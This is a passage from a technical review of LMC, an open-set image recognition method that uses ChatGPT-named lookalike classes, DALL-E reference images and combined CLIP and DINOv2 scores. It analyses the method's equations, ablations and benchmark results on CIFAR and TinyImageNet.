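Suppose "ladybug" is one of 20 known classes. LMC first prompts ChatGPT to describe the visual features of every class, then to identify which features distinguish the ladybug from the others. The third prompt is "Can you list other classes that also share these discriminative visual features?"

In Qu and colleagues' example, the answers include the tortoise beetle and the ladybird spider. Tortoise beetles have a domed shell much like a ladybug's, and the male ladybird spider has a red back with black spots. LMC adds both names to the list as simulated classes. It repeats the same three questions for each of the other known classes, one after another or in parallel.

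The last two questions follow the two parts of the definition of a spurious-discriminative feature. EOE instead prompts the language model directly for classes that look similar. Qu and colleagues took the step-by-step questions from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. LMC uses the feature descriptions only as this reasoning.

ChatGPT's answers depend on the whole list of classes. If the other classes are goldfish and school bus, six legs are enough to distinguish a ladybug, and almost any insect would be a reasonable answer to the third question. If the list already contains several beetles, ChatGPT has to give a more specific feature, such as the spots.

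The questions are about what the classes look like, so they suit cases like the ox and the bighorn. They are less likely to produce a name for an empty snowfield, which matches only the polar bear's surroundings.

### Repeating the questions with a longer list

One round of questions may miss some of the features that unknown classes share with the ladybug, so LMC adds the tortoise beetle and the ladybird spider to the list and repeats all three questions. Qu and colleagues call this step self-checking. The spider also has a red back with black spots, so that feature no longer distinguishes the ladybug from everything on the list. ChatGPT has to give other features, which may lead to other classes.

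LMC stops when ChatGPT returns no new classes, or after it runs the set of questions three times in total. The questions do not specify how many classes to name, because the best number may differ between known classes.

Each round probably also brings the suggestions closer to the ladybug, since the features that still distinguish it become more specific. This could cause the same problem as in the bighorn example, where adding "mountain sheep" took probability away from real bighorns. EOE removes names that match a known class, but the published description of LMC includes no such filter. Even "ladybird spider" contains the British name for a ladybug, so CLIP may partly match it to pictures of ladybugs.

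After self-checking, LMC asks ChatGPT to name classes unlike those on the list. Qu and colleagues add these because any kind of object can turn up in practice. The idea comes from DIAS.

The final list therefore contains both lookalikes and unrelated classes, so the user does not have to choose between near and far unknowns, unlike with EOE. The added names lower the closed-set score by enlarging the softmax denominator, as in systems that use names alone.

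### Ten pictures of each class

LMC next asks ChatGPT for ten descriptions of each class, known or simulated, with a different scene in each. DALL-E draws one picture from each description:

$$i_y^k = \text{DALL-E}(d_y^k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $d_y^k$ is the $k$-th description of class $y$, $i_y^k$ is the image generated from it, and $K$ is 10. With 20 known classes, this gives 200 images of known classes, plus 10 for each simulated class.

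Qu and colleagues added images generated by DALL-E because pictures can show details that text lacks. CLIP's text encoder can represent "tortoise beetle" only through what it learned from captions. If few captions mentioned the insect, that representation may reflect the separate words "tortoise" and "beetle" more than the animal. A picture can show the shape of the shell and how far it covers the legs. But DALL-E also learned from captioned pictures, so it may draw a rare insect badly.

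Varied scenes could also stop the reference images from sharing one background. To see why, let $v$ be the DINO vector of the test picture and $r_1, \dots, r_K$ those of the reference images of one class. LMC multiplies $v$ by each of them and averages the results, which is the same as multiplying $v$ by their mean:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v\cdot r_k \;=\; v\cdot \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

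Suppose each $r_k$ is the sum of a ladybug part, which is the same in every picture, and a scene part. If all ten pictures show a green leaf, the leaf's contribution stays at full strength in the mean, and any test picture with a green leaf becomes more similar to "ladybug". If the ten scenes have nothing in common, their parts mostly cancel out. If these parts have equal length and point in random directions, their mean is typically about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of that length, while the ladybug part keeps its full length. Real DINO vectors do not separate this cleanly, but averaging should still weaken whatever varies between the pictures.

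LMC prompts ChatGPT for different scenes, but not for unusual ones. ChatGPT might put the ladybug on a leaf, a flower and a blade of grass, so most of the pictures would still be green. Most polar bear scenes might contain snow or ice, which would remain in the mean. Qu and colleagues wanted varied pictures to describe each class better, and did not present them as a way to remove shared backgrounds.

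### Checking and redrawing the pictures

Some of the generated pictures don't represent their class well. To find them, LMC runs each one through CLIP, with every name on the expanded list as a possible answer:

$$p_{\text{assess}} = \text{softmax}\left(\text{CLIP}_{\text{vis}}(i_y^k)\,\text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(D)^{T}\right)$$

$D$ is the set of prompts, each of which is "a photo of" followed by a class name. $\text{CLIP}_{\text{vis}}$ and $\text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The $T$ transposes the matrix of text vectors so that the product contains one similarity per class.

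LMC keeps the picture if its intended class $y$ receives the highest probability. If another class $u$ ranks first, LMC sends the description back to ChatGPT with the comment that it seems more like $u$, and prompts ChatGPT to revise it to bring out the characteristics of $y$. DALL-E then generates a new picture from the revised description. Qu and colleagues call this cross-assessment because one model's output serves as feedback for another.

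Suppose CLIP matches one of the ladybug pictures to "tortoise beetle". ChatGPT receives that name but not the picture, so the name of the wrong class is its only clue to what went wrong. It might then add black spots to the description.

The simulated classes make this check stricter. A vaguely drawn red beetle would easily match "ladybug" better than "goldfish" or "school bus", but now it also has to match "ladybug" better than "tortoise beetle".

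LMC repeats the checking and redrawing for up to three cycles, then discards any images that still fail, so a class can end up with fewer than ten reference images.

The descriptions were rarely the problem. Qu and colleagues asked three volunteers to review 1,000 descriptions, and the volunteers considered 3% unreasonable before cross-assessment and none afterwards. Rewriting may therefore help mainly by specifying features that the first version left for DALL-E to fill in.

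The check may also remove some of the variety in the scenes. If "brown bear" is one of the simulated classes and DALL-E draws a polar bear on grass, CLIP might match the image to "brown bear". ChatGPT could then revise the description to put the bear on snow, because that is an easy way to make it sound more like a polar bear. The reference images that pass would then contain the background that CLIP already associates with polar bears.

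### Why LMC uses a second encoder

LMC uses DINOv2 to compare the test picture with the reference images, though it could also have used CLIP's image encoder. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on a large, curated collection of pictures without captions. Zhang and colleagues describe the training of the first version, DINO, as matching the representations of two altered copies of the same picture.

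Qu and colleagues argue that the two encoders complement each other because CLIP matches the image to the overall concept behind a name, while DINO compares small patches of images and so captures local details. However, their equations include only a product of the images' features, with no separate step for matching patches.

Later research suggests another possible reason to avoid CLIP here. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) point out that CLIP's training compares pictures with text but never pictures with each other. Two photographs of cats could both be close to the word "cat" and still be far apart. To test whether this matters, they adjusted an artificial word until CLIP's text vector for it resembled the query picture's vector, then used the text vector to search for similar pictures. This worked better than searching with the picture's own vector.

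Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, disagree with this explanation. They argue that a picture's similarities to many different texts leave little freedom in where its vector can lie. In a space with $d$ dimensions, let the rows of a matrix $A$ be $d$ linearly independent text vectors, and let $s$ contain the picture's similarity to each. The picture's vector $x$ must then satisfy

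$$A x = s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = A^{-1}s$$

The images' similarities to the texts determine their similarities to each other, but this does not show that the similarities between images are the best ones for a particular task.

They also tested the encoders on an easy dataset of cats and dogs, using each picture to search for others of the same animal. CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder reached a mean average precision (a measure of how high the right pictures rank) of 87.1%, compared with 81.8% for the ViT-B/14 version of DINOv2, the size that LMC uses, so DINO is not always better at comparing pictures.

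Herzog and Wang attribute both encoders' errors to the other things in the pictures. Pictures of a cat and a dog on the same sofa have much in common, so an encoder that represents the whole picture should place them fairly close together. LMC's use of DINO has the same problem, because a test picture may resemble a reference image for reasons unrelated to its class.

Using several reference images may reduce this problem. In the same experiment, DINOv2 classified 76.2% of the images correctly with one labelled example of each animal and 97.3% with 16 of each. The examples were real photographs of only two classes, so LMC's generated images may not help as much.

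The case for a second encoder is stronger if the two encoders make different mistakes. CLIP learned to link snow with the words "polar bear" from captions, which DINO's training did not use. But DINO can still match snow in a test image to snow in a reference image, so it helps with this error only if the reference images also show other backgrounds.

### From two comparisons to one score

At test time, LMC compares a picture $x$ with the names and the reference images of all the classes on the expanded list. Let $Y_c$ be the set of closed-set classes and $Y_v$ the set of simulated classes. CLIP compares the picture with the names:

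$$p_{\text{CLIP}} = \text{softmax}\left(\text{CLIP}_{\text{vis}}(x)\,\text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(D)^{T}\right)$$

For DINO, let $I_y$ be the remaining reference images of class $y$ and $|I_y|$ their number. LMC averages the similarities between the test picture and these images, then applies softmax across the classes:

$$\ell_y = \frac{1}{|I_y|}\sum_{i\in I_y} \text{DINO}(x)\cdot\text{DINO}(i), \qquad p_{\text{DINO}}(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_{j\in Y_c\cup Y_v} e^{\ell_j}}$$

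The last step mixes the two probabilities and takes the highest value among the closed-set classes:

$$p(y) = \alpha\,p_{\text{CLIP}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{DINO}}(y), \qquad S = \max_{y\in Y_c} p(y)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.6, so CLIP counts for slightly more than DINO. $S$ is the closed-set score.

Suppose the known classes are ladybug, goldfish and school bus, and the simulated ones are tortoise beetle and ladybird spider. The unknown picture shows a firebug, another red and black insect. The table gives invented values for the inputs to softmax and the resulting probability of "ladybug".

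| Picture and encoder | Ladybug | Goldfish | School bus | Tortoise beetle | Ladybird spider | Probability of "ladybug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebug, CLIP | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 50% |
| Firebug, DINO | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 27% |
| Ladybug, CLIP | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 6 | 82% |
| Ladybug, DINO | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 88% |

The firebug's score is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 0.41, and the ladybug's is about 0.84. Without the two simulated classes, the scores would be 0.95 and almost 1, which leaves a very narrow gap in which to set a threshold.

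The mixture also lowers the score when the encoders disagree. If both give "ladybug" 90%, the score is 0.90. If CLIP gives it 90% but DINO gives it 5% and "goldfish" 90%, the score falls to 0.56. This helps when the two encoders assign an unknown picture to different classes, but it also lowers the score of a known picture that only one of them misclassifies.

Other systems vary the weights from picture to picture. CaFo gives more weight to predictions that agree with CLIP's zero-shot answer. *Distilling Knowledge from Multiple Foundation Models for Zero-shot Image classification* (2024), which also uses ChatGPT, DALL-E, CLIP and DINO, weights predictions by their confidence. Such weighting makes sense for choosing a name from a closed list, but CaFo's rule could make unknown pictures harder to reject, because it gives less weight to the disagreement that might reveal them.

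How much each encoder contributes also depends on a factor, missing from LMC's equations, that scales similarities before softmax. The ZOC test script *tinyimagenet_eval.py* multiplies CLIP's similarities by 100. Qu and colleagues borrowed part of their code from ZOC, so LMC probably does the same for CLIP.

The right factor for DINO is less obvious. Suppose the cosine similarities between a picture and the references for five classes are 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Without a factor, the best class receives 27% of the probability, not far above the 20% of an even split, and DINO would hardly affect which pictures LMC rejects. With a factor of 100, the same class receives almost 100%. DINO's influence at an $\alpha$ of 0.6 would therefore depend heavily on the factor.

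### Preparation and running time

Qu and colleagues timed LMC on TinyImageNet with 20 known classes. Preparation took about 39 minutes:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Naming the simulated classes | 5.2 |
| Generating and checking the reference images | 32.7 |
| Computing and storing the CLIP and DINO vectors | 1.0 |

A script can run all of these steps automatically. Afterwards, LMC processed about 45 test pictures a second on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. It is this fast because the vectors of the names and reference images are already computed, so only the test picture has to pass through the two image encoders.

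Changing the list of known classes requires repeating at least part of the preparation. Even one new class can change which features distinguish the existing ones, and therefore which simulated classes ChatGPT should suggest.

Repeating the preparation with the original models is becoming impossible. OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its programming interface on 12 May 2026 and scheduled GPT-3.5-turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Using LMC with a new list of classes will therefore require substitutes for DALL-E and GPT-3.5-turbo. Others can still run the final comparison on TinyImageNet, because Qu and colleagues have published a set of simulated classes and generated pictures for it. They note that this set gives slightly better results than those in the paper.

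## What LMC's experiments show and leave untested

Qu and colleagues claim that LMC relies less on spurious-discriminative features, such as the horns that a bighorn shares with an ox. Their main evidence is a higher AUROC on standard open-set tests. But LMC differs from most earlier systems in its encoders, reference images and simulated classes, and any of these could raise the score. Qu and colleagues also tested versions of LMC with parts removed or changed, which helps to separate their effects.

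### Four tests

Qu and colleagues used four protocols and averaged each result over five splits into known and unknown classes:

- In CIFAR10, six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are known and the other four are unknown.
- In CIFAR+10, four CIFAR-10 classes are known and ten CIFAR-100 classes are unknown.
- CIFAR+50 is the same, but with 50 unknown classes.
- In TinyImageNet, 20 classes are known and 180 are unknown.

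The table compares LMC's AUROC with that of other methods. The baseline uses the same CLIP and DINO encoders and generated pictures of the known classes, but no simulated classes. PMAL and MLS are two of the best methods that train on photographs of the known classes. Figures after "±" show the spread over the five splits, where available.

| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
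|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAS | 85.0 ± 2.2 | 92.0 ± 1.1 | 91.6 ± 0.7 | 73.1 ± 1.5 |
| MLS | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| PMAL | 95.1 | 97.8 | 96.9 | 83.1 |
| ZOC | 93.0 ± 1.7 | 97.8 ± 0.6 | 97.6 ± 0.0 | 84.6 ± 1.0 |
| Baseline | 93.7 ± 1.7 | 96.5 ± 0.6 | 95.1 ± 1.3 | 83.5 ± 2.7 |
| LMC | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 98.9 ± 0.7 | 98.5 ± 0.4 | 86.7 ± 1.4 |

LMC has the highest average in every column. On TinyImageNet, its lead of 3.2 points over the baseline is not much larger than the baseline's spread. Qu and colleagues do not report the difference on each split, which would be more informative because some splits are harder than others for every method. Still, LMC beats the baseline on all four tests, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

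On TinyImageNet, the baseline ranks 16.5% of known-unknown pairs in the wrong order and LMC 13.3%, so LMC removes about a fifth of the baseline's errors. On CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, it removes more than two thirds.

This pattern is slightly at odds with the claim about shared features. Qu and colleagues describe the four known classes in CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 as a random sample, but the test behind the 97.8% ZOC figure they quote used vehicles as the known classes and animals as the unknown ones. If LMC's test used the same classes, LMC removed the largest share of errors where known and unknown objects have the least in common.

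### Whether pre-training explains the lead

Most of the older methods in the comparison did not have encoders trained on web-scale data. On TinyImageNet, LMC beats DIAS, the method Qu and colleagues use in their horns example, by 13.6 points, but the baseline already beats DIAS by 10.4. The simulated classes therefore account for only a small part of LMC's lead.

However, pre-training alone does not always beat the best trained methods. CLIP with only the known names scores 81.1% on TinyImageNet, below MLS and PMAL. The baseline, which also has DINO, scores slightly higher than both on TinyImageNet but lower than PMAL on all three CIFAR tests. This agrees with Miller and colleagues, who reject the assumption that training on internet-scale data has solved the open-set problem. MLS and PMAL also had an advantage, since they trained on photographs of the known classes and LMC used none.

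ZOC is a fairer comparison because it is also built on CLIP, and its *tinyimagenet_eval.py* loads the same ViT-B/32 encoder that LMC uses. But ZOC has no DINO encoder or reference images, so its 2.1-point deficit on TinyImageNet does not show that LMC's names are better.

### Separating the names from the pictures

Qu and colleagues also tested each encoder by itself on TinyImageNet. The table arranges these results by whether the list included simulated classes.

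| Comparison at test time | Known classes only | With simulated classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| DINO with pictures | 82.9% (real photographs) | 84.4% (generated pictures) |
| Both | 83.5% | 86.7% |

With CLIP alone, the simulated names add only 1.0 point, bringing LMC to 82.1%, below ZOC's 84.6% with the same type of encoder. ZOC may have better competing names because it generates new words for each test picture, while LMC's list is fixed. The two systems also use different prompts and scores, so the names may not explain the whole difference. The full LMC system's lead over ZOC therefore depends on DINO and the reference images.

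The two DINO results are harder to compare because they used different kinds of reference images. Without simulated classes, DINO used randomly selected training photographs, since it had no other model to generate pictures. With simulated classes, it used LMC's generated pictures. Real photographs are probably better references. When Qu and colleagues added as many training photographs as there were generated pictures, LMC's AUROC rose from 86.7% to 87.5%, while generating 15 pictures per class instead of ten made no difference. The 1.5-point gap between the DINO results may therefore understate what simulated classes add.

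How much each part adds also depends on the order in which we add them. Starting from CLIP with the known names, the simulated names add 1.0 point, and DINO with the reference images then adds 4.6. In the opposite order, DINO and the pictures of known classes add 2.4 points, and the simulated classes then add 3.2. Simulated classes seem to help more when the system can compare the test picture with pictures of those classes as well as with their names.

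### How LMC gets its names and pictures

Other ablations changed how LMC prepares its list and its pictures. The table shows their AUROC on TinyImageNet.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full LMC | 86.7% |
| One direct question for similar classes, asked once | 84.1% |
| The same direct question, repeated with the longer list | 85.6% |
| Three questions, asked once | 85.9% |
| GPT-3 in place of GPT-3.5 | 85.2% |
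| No check of the generated pictures | 84.5% |
| Pictures that fail the check discarded, none redrawn | 84.9% |
| Pictures redrawn without telling ChatGPT which class CLIP chose | 85.4% |
| One picture per class | 83.5% |
| Five pictures per class | 86.2% |

LMC scores only 0.6 points above the baseline when it uses a single direct question, so the benefit of simulated classes depends heavily on the questions used to generate them. Repeating the three questions raised AUROC from 85.9% after one round to 86.4% after two and 86.7% after three, but a fourth round added nothing. If later rounds produced names too close to the known classes, the harm was smaller than the benefit on this test.

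More rounds also produce more names, and even random strings can improve detection. The number of names is probably not the main cause of the improvement, because when Qu and colleagues had ChatGPT name only one class each time it answered the third question, AUROC was still 86.2%, compared with 86.4% for four classes. But they did not replace the names with an equal number of unrelated words, or leave out the final group of dissimilar classes. Either test would have helped to show whether shared features make the names useful.

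Checking the pictures adds 2.2 points, but most of that gain requires redrawing the ones that fail. Telling ChatGPT which wrong class CLIP chose adds 1.3 points over a general request for a better description.

With one picture per class, AUROC falls to the baseline's level, although the baseline had more pictures of each known class. This fits the argument that averaging over several scenes weakens the features particular to any one of them. But a single picture can also be a poor example of its class for other reasons, such as an odd pose.

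Qu and colleagues justify using three rounds and ten pictures with results on the same TinyImageNet test that they use to compare LMC with other systems. Choosing settings this way can exaggerate a result. The effect is probably small, because AUROC had almost stopped rising at the chosen values and LMC also leads on the CIFAR tests.

### Larger encoders help more

Replacing DINO's ViT-B/14 with the larger ViT-L/14 raised AUROC on TinyImageNet from 86.7% to 90.3%. The still larger ViT-G/14 reached 91.2%, 4.5 points above ViT-B/14, whereas adding simulated classes to the baseline gained 3.2 points. Replacing CLIP's ViT-B/32 with the larger ViT-L/14 also raised AUROC, to 89.5%.

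A larger encoder does not change the list of names, so these gains cannot come from giving "horns" more classes to match. Vaze, Han and colleagues suggest a more general explanation in *Open-Set Recognition*. They found that a classifier's ability to reject unknown pictures correlates strongly with its accuracy on known classes, across architectures and training objectives. An encoder that represents animals in more detail will usually be better at both tasks.

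Combining models can also improve ordinary classification accuracy, as *Distilling Knowledge from Multiple Foundation Models for Zero-shot Image classification* reports for ChatGPT, DALL-E, CLIP and DINO on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Part of LMC's advantage over other systems could therefore come from recognising everything better, without any change in how it handles misleading cues.

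Better recognition may reduce reliance on spurious cues, for example if a larger DINO distinguishes a bighorn's curled horns from an ox's. We cannot use AUROC to tell this apart from a general improvement. Qu and colleagues also did not run the baseline with the larger encoders, so we do not know whether simulated classes still add 3 points with a better encoder.

### When a simulated class is also a test class

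Qu and colleagues divided the unknown TinyImageNet classes into those on LMC's list of simulated classes and those not on it, to check whether exact matches between simulated and unknown classes explain LMC's results.

| Unknown classes | Baseline | LMC | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also on LMC's list | 83.5% | 93.1% | 9.6 |
| Not on LMC's list | 83.6% | 86.5% | 2.9 |

LMC gains far more on unknown classes whose exact names are on its list, but in each split at most six of the 180 are. With six matches, the average of the two LMC figures, weighted by number of classes, is 86.7%, which is the overall result. Exact matches therefore contribute only about 0.2 points, so Qu and colleagues are right that LMC's success does not come from guessing the test classes.

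Some classes in the second row may still be closely related to a simulated class. If LMC simulated "beetle" and the test contained "dung beetle", comparing the names would find no match, even though "beetle" would fit the picture almost perfectly. A stricter test would also remove synonyms, broader terms and subtypes.

The baseline scored about the same on both groups, at 83.5% and 83.6%. If ChatGPT had picked out classes that share misleading features with the known ones, we would expect the baseline to score lower on the first group, because it would confuse those classes with known ones more often. The similar scores suggest that ChatGPT did not, but the evidence is weak because the first group is very small and may include some of the dissimilar classes that LMC adds at the end. A similar comparison with more classes, and with the lookalikes kept separate, would test the central idea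 directly.

### Unknown pictures from other datasets

In a further test, the known classes came from CIFAR-10 and the unknown images came from ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. ImageNet and LSUN each appear in a cropped and a resized version. For this test, Qu and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number at a particular threshold.

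| Unknown pictures | Best trained method | ZOC | LMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cropped | 85.8 | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet, resized | 83.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 |
| LSUN, cropped | 86.8 | 87.4 | 91.5 |
| LSUN, resized | 88.2 | 86.8 | 93.5 |

LMC leads every time, so its advantage extends beyond tests that split the classes of one dataset. But these results provide little evidence about shared features, because a scene such as a bedroom has no beak or horns and looks little like an aeroplane or a frog. Even so, LMC's lead over the next best method is larger on the LSUN scenes (4.1 and 5.3 points) than on the ImageNet pictures (2.2 and 2.6 points).

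The ImageNet pictures are more likely to share features with the known classes, but some may also belong to those classes. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and "dog" is one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Unless someone removed these pictures, a system would lose points for correctly recognising a dog.

This comparison also has no baseline. CLIP and DINO might do nearly as well without simulated classes on such different pictures. Qu and colleagues do not state how they set LMC's threshold, which can strongly affect F1.

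### What the printed OSCR formula measures

LMC's improvement looks even larger in OSCR, which also requires known pictures to receive the right name.

| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.1 ± 1.1 | 94.0 ± 1.4 | 92.8 ± 1.1 | 75.1 ± 5.0 |
| LMC | 93.6 ± 1.5 | 96.8 ± 0.7 | 96.4 ± 0.4 | 80.6 ± 3.4 |

On TinyImageNet, LMC gains 5.5 points in OSCR and 3.2 in AUROC. But the printed OSCR formula divides by the known classes' total probability, which cancels the effect of simulated classes for a single softmax and removes most of it for LMC's mixture of two.

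To see this, let $m_C$ be the total probability that CLIP gives to the known classes when the list includes the simulated ones, and let $m_D$ be the same total for DINO. Let $q_C(y)$ and $q_D(y)$ be the probabilities that CLIP and DINO would give to class $y$ if the list contained only the known classes. Adding names to a softmax scales the probabilities of all the known classes by the same factor, so

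$$p_{\text{CLIP}}(y) = m_C\,q_C(y), \qquad p_{\text{DINO}}(y) = m_D\,q_D(y)$$

LMC mixes these with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Since $q_C$ and $q_D$ each add up to 1 over the known classes, the mixture's total for those classes is $\alpha m_C + (1-\alpha)m_D$. Dividing by it gives

$$\frac{p(y)}{\sum_{j\in Y_c}p(j)} = w\,q_C(y) + (1-w)\,q_D(y), \qquad w = \frac{\alpha m_C}{\alpha m_C + (1-\alpha)m_D}$$

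The baseline's score is $\alpha q_C(y) + (1-\alpha)q_D(y)$. When LMC and the baseline use the same reference images, they differ only in the weight. LMC replaces $\alpha$ with $w$, which shifts weight toward whichever encoder leaves more probability on the known classes. If both encoders leave the same amount, $w$ equals $\alpha$ and the simulated classes have no effect, even if they absorb 90% of the probability.

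In the earlier example with invented numbers, LMC lowered the firebug's score for "ladybug" from 0.95 to 0.41. CLIP assigned 51% of its probability to the known classes and DINO assigned 29%, so $w$ is 0.72 and the divided score is 0.96, slightly above the baseline's 0.95. The real ladybug scores almost 1 either way, so the division removes nearly all of the separation that LMC created between the two insects.

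The weighting could still improve OSCR, since it can change which known class scores highest and what that score is. But it would be surprising if this alone raised OSCR by more than the full effect of simulated classes raises AUROC. The code may therefore calculate OSCR without the division, as Dhamija and colleagues do when they compare the highest known-class probability directly with a threshold.

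The published figures are compatible with this. Without the division, AUROC minus OSCR is the share of pairs of one known and one unknown picture in which the known picture is misnamed and scores higher than the unknown one. On TinyImageNet, that share would fall from 8.4% for the baseline to 6.1% for LMC. This is plausible, because simulated classes can lower the scores of misnamed known pictures as well as those of unknown ones.

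The ZOC script calculates only AUROC, so it does not help settle the question. Running LMC's released code with and without the division would help. The answer does not affect the AUROC results, because LMC's closed-set score does not use that division.

### No experiment changes a cue

For direct evidence about misleading features, Qu and colleagues show a few test pictures of animals with beaks. LMC correctly separates the known animals from the unknown ones, and the researchers conclude that it relies less on such features. These are selected examples, and a system could classify them correctly using the feathers, body shape or background.

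The LMC paper doesn't include a direct test, which would alter only the beak or the horns and measure how much the closed-set score changes. The argument for LMC rests instead on the softmax formula, and is stronger than the lack of such a test might suggest.

Suppose a cue of strength $h$ adds equally to the logits of a set of classes $H$, which includes the known class with the highest score $S$. The effect of slightly strengthening the cue is then

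$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial h} = S\left(1-\sum_{j\in H}p_j\right)$$

When the bighorn is the only horned animal on the list, $H$ contains one class. Adding gazelle and buffalo puts more of the probability in $H$, so the horns have less influence on the score. With the invented logits used earlier for the ox, the derivative falls from 0.13 to 0.013. If removing the horns lowers all three logits by 2, the ox's closed-set score drops from 0.84 to 0.42 without the added names, but only from 0.26 to 0.20 with them.

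In this sense, simulated classes can make the decision rely less on a cue without changing the encoders. Whether LMC achieves this depends on whether ChatGPT names classes that share the cue and whether CLIP and DINO respond to the cue equally for all of them. Researchers could measure both by editing the horns out of photographs and comparing how much LMC's score and the baseline's change.

The formula does not guarantee that simulated classes reduce reliance on backgrounds. If snow raises the score of "polar bear" but not of any simulated class, snow remains a cue for "polar bear" alone after those classes are added. Qu and colleagues also do not break down their results by background, the way worst-group tests do, so their tests do not show how well LMC recognizes known animals in unusual places.

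### CLIP checks the reference images

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP relies on backgrounds. If CLIP rejects reference images with unusual backgrounds, this reliance could carry over to DINO's comparison.

The check raises AUROC from 84.5% to 86.7%, so it probably removes or repairs more bad pictures than it spoils. But it could still make LMC worse at recognising animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. Most ordinary photographs show animals in their usual surroundings, and references with typical backgrounds would match most of these well. LMC's tests do not select for unusual surroundings, so gains on typical photographs could hide this weakness in the overall score.

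Qu and colleagues could test this with their existing pictures by labelling the backgrounds and comparing the pictures that pass CLIP's check with those that fail. They could also have people, rather than CLIP, check the pictures, then test the human-checked and CLIP-checked references on CounterAnimal.

### Small pictures and short lists

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* argues that researchers have tested most open-set methods only on small datasets with few known classes, so it is unclear whether the methods would work with more. LMC's tests have the same limitation, with at most 20 known classes. The images are also small. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide and TinyImageNet images are 64, which leaves little detail of a beak or a shell to compare.

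A longer list of known classes could cause problems at several steps. Having ChatGPT describe every known class is easy for 20 classes but unwieldy for 1,000. LMC would need 10,000 generated pictures for 1,000 known classes before generating any for simulated classes. If preparation time grew in proportion to the number of known classes, it would rise from 39 minutes to about 32 hours. ZOC's results show that a system can do well with 20 known classes but do much worse than ordinary softmax with 1,000.

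EOE, which also takes its names from a language model, improved on softmax with all of ImageNet's classes, which gives some reason for optimism about LMC's names. But this result doesn't show that the generated images, which contribute much of LMC's gain, would work as well.

The classes in these tests are also mostly common animals and objects, which ChatGPT can describe and DALL-E can draw. For rare insects or industrial parts, ChatGPT might invent features or name classes that don't share them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) try to reduce this problem in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Multimodality and Knowledge Graphs*. CLIP would assess the resulting pictures poorly if the class names were rare in its training captions. Larger pictures might help LMC, though, because DINO could compare details that are invisible at 64 pixels.

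## Later systems that use generated or reference images

LMC's reference images depend on what ChatGPT writes about each class. If ChatGPT gives an insect the wrong markings, DALL-E will probably draw them, and CLIP's check may let the picture through. Liu and colleagues extended LMC with steps that correct the descriptions. Other researchers have compared how well reference pictures and names work, or used generated pictures of unknowns to train a classifier.

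### Correcting the descriptions

The system that Liu and colleagues built names simulated classes with much the same questions as LMC, and CLIP again checks the generated pictures. It adds three steps:

1. It looks up each description in Wikipedia and corrects or completes it. This should remove invented facts and help with words that have several meanings, such as "crane".
2. It gives LLaVA, a multimodal language model, the description together with the picture drawn from it. LLaVA writes a more detailed description, and the image generator draws a new picture from that.
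3. A fusion network combines the vector of the picture with the vector of the corrected text to produce probabilities for the classes.

The system then keeps the ten most accurate descriptions of each class. Liu and colleagues call Wikipedia a knowledge graph, meaning a database of things and the relations between them.

The role of the third step is unclear. The fusion network contains a linear layer and transformer blocks, which normally need training, but the paper describes the whole system as training-free and does not explain where the network's weights come from. The final score uses the same formula as LMC, with a weight of 0.6 on CLIP, and this formula does not include the fused vector. The new steps therefore probably affect the score mainly by improving the reference pictures.

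| Measure and system | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, LMC | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 98.9 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 1.4 |
| AUROC, Liu and colleagues | 98.4 ± 0.02 | 99.5 ± 0.002 | 89.2 ± 0.03 |
| OSCR, LMC | 93.6 ± 1.5 | 96.8 ± 0.7 | 80.6 ± 3.4 |
| OSCR, Liu and colleagues | 95.9 ± 0.02 | 96.9 ± 0.008 | 82.9 ± 0.05 |

The LMC figures are almost certainly copied from Qu and colleagues, since they match the published figures to the last digit, including the spreads. A new run would have used new answers from ChatGPT and new pictures from DALL-E, so at least some digits should have changed. The two systems may have been tested on different random splits into known and unknown classes, which could explain part of the difference between their results.

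Liu and colleagues also added their components one at a time on TinyImageNet:

| Components | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Repeated questions | 85.6% |
| Redrawing of pictures | 85.9% |
| Both | 86.7% |
| Both, with picture-based refinement of the text | 87.6% |
| Both, with Wikipedia | 88.5% |
| All four | 89.2% |

The first three figures also appear in the LMC paper, but there 85.6% comes from a different experiment, in which Qu and colleagues repeated a single direct question and kept the checking and redrawing of pictures. Without the checking and redrawing, LMC scored 84.5%, so the 85.6% probably comes from the LMC paper and is mislabeled here. Only the last three results are new. They suggest that Wikipedia helps about twice as much as refining the text with pictures (1.8 points compared with 0.9). Liu and colleagues attribute this to Wikipedia adding outside knowledge, whereas the refinement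 relies on what the models already contain.

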